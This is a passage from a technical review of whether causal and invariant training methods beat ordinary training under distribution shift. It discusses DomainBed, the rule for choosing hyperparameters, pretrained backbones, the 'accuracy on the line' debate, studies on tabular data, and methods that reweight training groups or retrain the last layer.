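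The last three rows show that a network can also be robust without separation. Rebalancing trains the network more often on the rare combinations of class and spurious feature. On the digits, it gave an AUC of 0.97 while stroke thickness remained easy to read from the class pair. Adding a maximum mean discrepancy penalty raised the leakage to 98% without lowering the AUC. The penalty requires the two pairs to have the same distribution, and two copies of the same signal would also meet that requirement, so its failure to separate them is not surprising. Across all ten methods in the study, the correlation between leakage and AUC was −0.92 for the radiographs, −0.64 for the retinal scans and only −0.31 for the digits.

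A classifier can ignore a spurious feature that is present in its input. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) gives a theorem that splits the error on the worst group into the final classifier's reliance on spurious directions and its reliance on core directions. If the final weights are at right angles to the "stroke thickness" direction, thickness does not affect the prediction, even when it is easy to detect from the features. Entangled features make such weights harder to find. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) combined CIFAR-10 objects with handwritten digits as the spurious feature, and scored how far predictions depended on the object alone. Ordinary training scored 69.9%, and retraining only the last layer raised this to 81.6%. A network that had never learned to use the digits scored nearly 100%.

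Separation by penalty also has drawbacks. Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) found in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* that the mutual information penalty raised digit accuracy under the reversed correlation from 79.3% to 94.2%, but lowered it from 98.2% to 93.5% on images like those in training. All these penalties also need a label for the spurious feature on each training image, which the four networks in the 2023 study did not have. The benefit also depends on the strength of the correlation. In the 2026 benchmark, no method did much better than ordinary training on the digits until the match between thickness and class exceeded 85%.

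For large pretrained networks, the evidence is still mostly correlational. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) fine-tuned vision transformers on images in which each shape appeared in only two colours. Those that represented shape and colour more separately performed better, including on new combinations. But the transformers also differed in their pretraining, which could have improved both separation and performance. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), a study of skin-lesion classifiers, reports that it could not attribute any difference between its separated networks and its ordinary baseline to separation, because they also differed in architecture, feature size and training.

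## How causal methods compare with ordinary training

A new method can beat ordinary training simply because its inventors gave it a larger network, stronger augmentation or more careful tuning than they gave the baseline. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a test suite that runs every method under the same conditions to rule this out. None of the thirteen alternatives tested, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM), was clearly better than ordinary training.

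### Equal terms for fourteen methods

DomainBed has seven image collections, each divided into environments. Two contain handwritten digits, coloured in one collection and rotated in the other. PACS has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects, and Terra Incognita has photographs from wildlife cameras in different places. The other three are VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet.

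1. Hide one environment for testing and train on the others.
2. Train 20 networks with each method, drawing settings such as the learning rate and the penalty weight at random.
3. Choose one of the 20 by a fixed rule.
4. Do this for every environment in turn, then repeat the whole study twice with new random choices.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 networks for their comparison. For all but the digit datasets, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with the same data augmentation for every method.

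The rule in step 3 is a problem because an engineer normally has no labelled images from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules. The first picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the omitted ones. The third, called the oracle, uses labelled images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid way to compare methods, but it shows what better selection might achieve. The table gives average accuracy over the seven collections.

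| Selection rule | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back training images | 66.6% | 65.4% | 64.8% | 67.5% |
| Leave one environment out | 63.2% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 65.0% |
| Oracle | 68.7% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 69.2% |

Group DRO gives more weight to environments with larger errors. CORAL, the best method under all three rules, matches the means and covariances of the features across environments and uses no causal graph. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ordinary training by more than one point, although CORAL leads by 1.8 points under the second rule. They found no statistically significant improvement for any method.

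Some earlier gains also disappeared when methods were tested under equal conditions. RSC reached 87.8% on PACS in its own paper but 85.2% in DomainBed, slightly below the 85.5% of ordinary training.

The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. On the five collections other than the digits, ordinary training averaged 58.0% with a ResNet-18 and 63.3% with a ResNet-50. Switching from ordinary training to CORAL with the ResNet-50 added only 1.3 points.

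### How the selection rule affects IRM

IRM's average hides large differences between collections.

| Method and selection rule | Coloured digits | Terra Incognita | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, held-back training images | 51.5% | 46.1% | 85.5% | 40.9% |
| IRM, held-back training images | 52.0% | 47.6% | 83.5% | 33.9% |
| Ordinary, oracle | 57.8% | 53.0% | 86.7% | 41.3% |
| IRM, oracle | 67.7% | 50.5% | 84.5% | 28.0% |

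Under the first rule, IRM scored 1.2 points lower than ordinary training on average, and 1.0 of those points came from DomainNet, where it scored seven points lower. On the coloured digits, IRM beat ordinary training by almost 10 points with the oracle but by only half a point without it.

With the digits, when the hidden environment is the one with reversed colours, the held-back images come from the two environments where colour predicts the label better than shape. The rule therefore selects a network that relies on colour, which will fail in the hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also note that most methods can reproduce ordinary training, for example with a penalty weight of zero. Selection on familiar images will favour such settings whenever the spurious feature is useful there.

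The digit scores also average three tests, and only one of them is hard in this way. In the other two, the training data include the environment with reversed colours, so even ordinary training has evidence that colour is unreliable. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) confirms that this evidence matters. In its experiments, adding a second environment with mostly reversed colours moved the worst-case accuracy of standard methods much closer to their median, but adding one in which colour indicated the correct label 70% of the time did not.

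Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because that choice requires an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones. IRM's oracle score shows that its penalty can produce a better network, but an engineer would need a way to recognise that network without test labels.

### Reruns on stronger pretrained networks

DomainBed used a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet. Later pretrained networks raised the scores of ordinary training far more than any method in DomainBed did. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) fitted linear classifiers to features from CLIP and DINOv2. The table compares the classifiers' average accuracy on PACS with DomainBed's figure.

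| Backbone | Ordinary training on PACS |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (DomainBed) | 85.5% |
| DINOv2, small | 87.6% |
| DINOv2, base | 93.8% |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 96.7% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 98.6% |

A perfect method could gain only 1.4 points with the largest CLIP model. The paper's own method, which gives the classifier information about the environment, usually beat ordinary training but had little or no advantage with the largest models.

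*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (July 2026) compared methods on several convolutional networks and transformers. Its baseline was linear probing, which trains only a final layer on frozen features. On strong backbones, the advantage of other leading methods over this baseline often shrank to almost nothing or became negative. For example, MIRO did worse than linear probing on a Swin transformer, and RISE did worse on DINOv2. The paper reports that only its own method kept a clear lead on every backbone. MIRO and RISE are not causal designs, so this result concerns specialised methods in general. But the October 2026 causal method that selects a graph during training also lost its advantage on photographs when its developers trained the whole network.

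High scores from pretrained networks may not show robustness to unfamiliar images. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which probably include many sketches and cartoons, so the "unseen" style in PACS may be familiar to it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that such overlap may inflate estimates of robustness. It therefore tests on 33 datasets and also uses a model that has "unlearned" some of its knowledge, to approximate unseen environments. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticised the standard definition of the task for not addressing pretrained weights. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues ask whether newer fine-tuning methods are better or only benefit from stronger pretraining.

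Larger pretraining does not remove every shortcut either. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that networks from ResNet-50 to large foundation models used a watermark as a clue for the ImageNet class "carton". Adding a transparent watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by 10.7% on average, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

### Whether the benchmarks can show a benefit

DomainBed's result would count against causal methods only if relying on spurious features lowered accuracy on its tests, and researchers disagree about whether it does. *Accuracy on the Line* reported that, across many models, accuracy under distribution shift rises with accuracy on familiar images. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. If spurious features did serious harm, the networks that exploit them best should score higher on familiar images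 and lower on shifted ones. The pattern therefore seems to suggest that such harm is rare.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that the spurious correlations in most of these test sets do not change in a harmful way. For the cows and camels, the background rule is more accurate than shape as long as more than 80% of the animals keep their usual background. A test set in which 85% do has a real distribution shift, but a causal network that ignored the background would score lower on it than one that relied on the background. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They find that most leading datasets still show accuracy on the line.

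Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the danger. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, and a benchmark in which nearly all patients have tubes would not reveal this failure.

An overall average can hide such failures even when the test set contains them. If 90% of the animals keep their usual background, the background rule beats shape by 10 points but gets every animal on an unusual background wrong. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched for such groups in common benchmarks. Its algorithm, OODSelect, finds subsets of the shifted images for which accuracy on the line does not hold. A search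 over many possible subsets could find some by chance, but the images it found have recognisable content in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The line is an imperfect test of a benchmark, though, because it depends on which networks are compared. If they all rely on the background equally and differ only in how well they recognise shapes, the better ones will score higher everywhere, even on images with misleading backgrounds. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with nuisance features can also break the line.

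The size of the shift matters too. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) orders shifts by size, starting with a replication of ImageNet's test set, where ordinary improvements carry over. Larger shifts make more features misleading and can break or reverse the correlation between performance on the original data and on the new data. Under extreme shifts, so many features are misleading that a network can learn almost nothing useful for the new data. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), measurements made for NICO++ showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

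DomainBed therefore gives engineers little reason to replace ordinary training with IRM if they expect shifts like those in its collections. But the collections provide little evidence about places where the background misleads, and IRM's largest gain came on the coloured digits, which were built to test that problem. CaaM also beat ordinary training by 15 to 19 points on the large NICO++ sets, with the same ResNet-18, which suggests that tests with varied contexts can produce different results.

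A suitable test of causal methods would need several properties:

- The spurious feature predicts the label in training, and its relation to the label changes enough in the test that using it lowers accuracy.
- The causal features remain visible and keep their relation to the label. Otherwise, no method can succeed.
- The training data include whatever the method needs to identify the spurious feature, such as environment labels or some cows on sand.
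- Every method gets the same backbone and tuning budget, and chooses its settings without test labels.
- Results appear separately for each dataset and for the groups where the spurious feature misleads.

For pretrained networks, researchers would also have to check whether the pretraining data contain images like those in the test. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change a correlation without anyone planning it.

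### Causal features in tables of data

When a causal network gains nothing on images, the results may not show whether it failed to find the causal features or found them and they didn't help. Tabular data avoids this problem because the variables are named, so experts can pick the causal ones by hand. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

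For each task, the researchers chose a strict set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome and a wider "arguably causal" set. In the diabetes task, the strict set was education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The wider set added features such as obesity and exercise, which affect diabetes but can also change because of it. The researchers classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to them. The number of features in each set varied greatly.

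| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained a range of models on each feature set, with 50 tuning trials per method, and tested them on familiar and new populations. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were more accurate than those with only causal features, on both kinds of population. They also lost no more accuracy on new populations than the causal models did. Models with the arguably causal features did better than those with the strict set, and adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy on new populations.

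On the eight tasks with enough environments for methods such as IRM, these methods typically did no better than standard models trained on one of the two causal sets. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory, but that data like these are unlikely to meet its assumptions. In their simulations, causal features did better only under strong shifts. They conclude that supporters of causal methods need to produce real datasets on which these methods succeed.

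The result applies only partly to images, because "causal" means something different there. In the diabetes table, keeping only the causes leaves a person's education, smoking, sex and marriage. It discards heart disease and blood pressure, which are informative and may be related to diabetes in much the same way in every population. Doing the same with a radiograph would mean discarding the shadow on the lung because the disease produced it. Causal image networks try to keep such signs and discard the background. If the object is clearly visible, they lose little information, and what remains, such as the full outline of a cow, is a much better basis for a prediction than the four facts left in the diabetes table.

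The tasks confirm on real data that a non-causal feature can still help classification in a new place, as the background does for the cows and camels under mild shifts.

### Reweighting and retraining the last layer

Simpler remedies than causal methods are available if the training set includes some images with unusual backgrounds and labels that identify them. In the cow and camel dataset, 19 animals appear on their usual background for every one on the other background. Group reweighting, one such remedy, counts each exception 19 times, so background no longer predicts species.

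The effect can be seen in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the animal is a cow. In the original data, a cow's outline adds ln 4, or 1.39, and sand subtracts ln 19, or 2.94. A cow-shaped animal on sand therefore gets a total of about −1.56, or a 17% chance of being labeled "cow". After reweighting, sand contributes nothing, and the outline's 1.39 gives an 80% chance, which is correct when the background is uninformative. Statisticians use the same method, called inverse probability weighting, to estimate treatment effects from hospital records. Reweighting is therefore a causal adjustment too, although it needs no special network.

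Group DRO adjusts such weights during training. As with long-tailed data, both versions can lose their effect once a large network fits every training image, because multiplying a loss near zero changes little.

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed a way around this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained a network normally, froze its backbone and fitted a new final layer to a small set of images with equal numbers from each combination of class and background. This works if the features already describe the object well and only the final layer gives the background too much weight. They reported that it could match or beat more elaborate methods on standard tests, including Waterbirds.

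Retraining cannot recover information that the backbone never learned, which may be why it only partly removed the reliance on digits in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier. However, keeping a good backbone frozen can help by itself, as it did for DINOv2 on images of birds with misleading backgrounds.

In Mao and colleagues' experiment on Waterbirds, group DRO, a group reweighting method, scored only one point below their causal method on the worst combination of bird and background, although the causal method needs no group labels. Comparing methods across papers on this test is unreliable, because ordinary training scored 52.0% in that experiment and 74.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's. That difference is almost as large as the causal method's gain over ordinary training in Mao and colleagues' experiment.

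Unlabelled images from the target environment can also help. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its non-causal method, using a very small number of these images, improved accuracy on Waterbirds by 38.9% over ordinary training. Most competing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper attributes this partly to the fact that some methods match features across environments, and may match the backgrounds instead of the birds. The reported score measures accuracy in one target environment with access to its images, so it is not comparable with the worst-group figures above.

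### Gains reported in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers on causal methods report clear improvements on the kind of data in DomainBed. In *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (January 2026), Cheng and Li divide a network's features into segments and test each one in two ways. To test necessity, they replace the segment with one from another image and check whether a correct prediction becomes wrong. To test sufficiency, they keep the segment, replace all the others and check whether the prediction stays correct. They score each segment by its worst results in any training environment, keep the few highest-scoring segments and train a new classifier on them.

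They trained on digits that were clean, noisy, blurred or low in contrast, then tested on four other alterations.

| Method | Rotated | Inverted colours | Thick strokes | Thin strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.8% | 9.8% | 90.7% | 38.4% |
| IRM | 97.2% | 38.3% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| Cheng and Li, best three segments | 95.5% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 75.8% |

The gains over IRM came entirely from inverted colours and thin strokes. IRM was slightly better on the other two alterations. On PACS, with two styles for training and two for testing, the method averaged 91.4%, against 83.5% for ordinary training and 85.7% for the best competitor. It led on five of the six splits and trailed MMD, which matches feature distributions, by 1.2 points on the sixth.

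These are large gains, but the comparison is weaker than DomainBed's. Cheng and Li do not name the PACS backbone or the tuning budget in their description of the experiments, and their tables have no error bars. The tables also omit a classifier built on randomly chosen segments, which would show whether the scores matter or using fewer features is enough to produce the gains.

The scores also depend on what the first classifier has learned. Suppose it relies on the background to tell cows from camels, and the background and the animal's outline are in separate segments. Keeping only the background preserves 95% of the correct answers, while keeping only the outline leaves the classifier guessing. Replacing the outline does not reduce accuracy. The background would therefore score as more necessary and more sufficient than the outline. The worst-case rule protects against this only if the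 background is unreliable in at least one training environment. Cheng and Li's theorem assumes that the segments already separate causal from spurious information and that the link between spurious features and labels varies between environments.

*Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) presents HSCM, which makes three versions of each image. The first keeps mainly colour by scrambling the phases of the image's Fourier transform. The second keeps texture as a collage of grey patches, and the third uses segmentation to isolate shape. The network learns how much weight to give each version, and trains with 16 transformations, such as brightness changes, added noise and rotation.

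The table compares it with the best earlier method in each test, when the network trained on all environments but one.

| Test | Best earlier method | HSCM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 87.00% | 87.74% | 0.74 points |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 90.12% | 91.06% | 0.94 points |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | 67.12% | 67.79% | 0.67 points |

These tests include no results for ordinary training and no error bars. RSC's accuracy on PACS was 2.6 points lower in DomainBed than in its own paper, so a lead of under one point could easily disappear in a rerun. An ordinary linear classifier on the smallest CLIP model in the 2025 comparison reached 95.0% on PACS, well above HSCM, but the CLIP model had far more pretraining.

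HSCM's lead over ordinary training was larger when it trained on a single environment. On PACS, it averaged 71.8%, compared with 60.7% for ordinary training and 69.9% for the best alternative, which therefore achieved most of the same gain. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HSCM averaged 93.0%, compared with 73.8% for ordinary training. Its accuracy was highest on the most severe corruption, at 94.4%, which is hard to explain because stronger corruption should remove information. The training transformations also include noise, one of the corruptions in the test.

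The causal derivation does not explain these gains. In the back-door formula, Tao and colleagues weight each value of the confounder by P(Z|X), but the correct weight is P(Z). With their weights, the sum is just P(Y|X), which ordinary training already learns. In practice, the network averages over altered copies of each image, so a fair baseline would be an ordinary network trained with the same 16 transformations.
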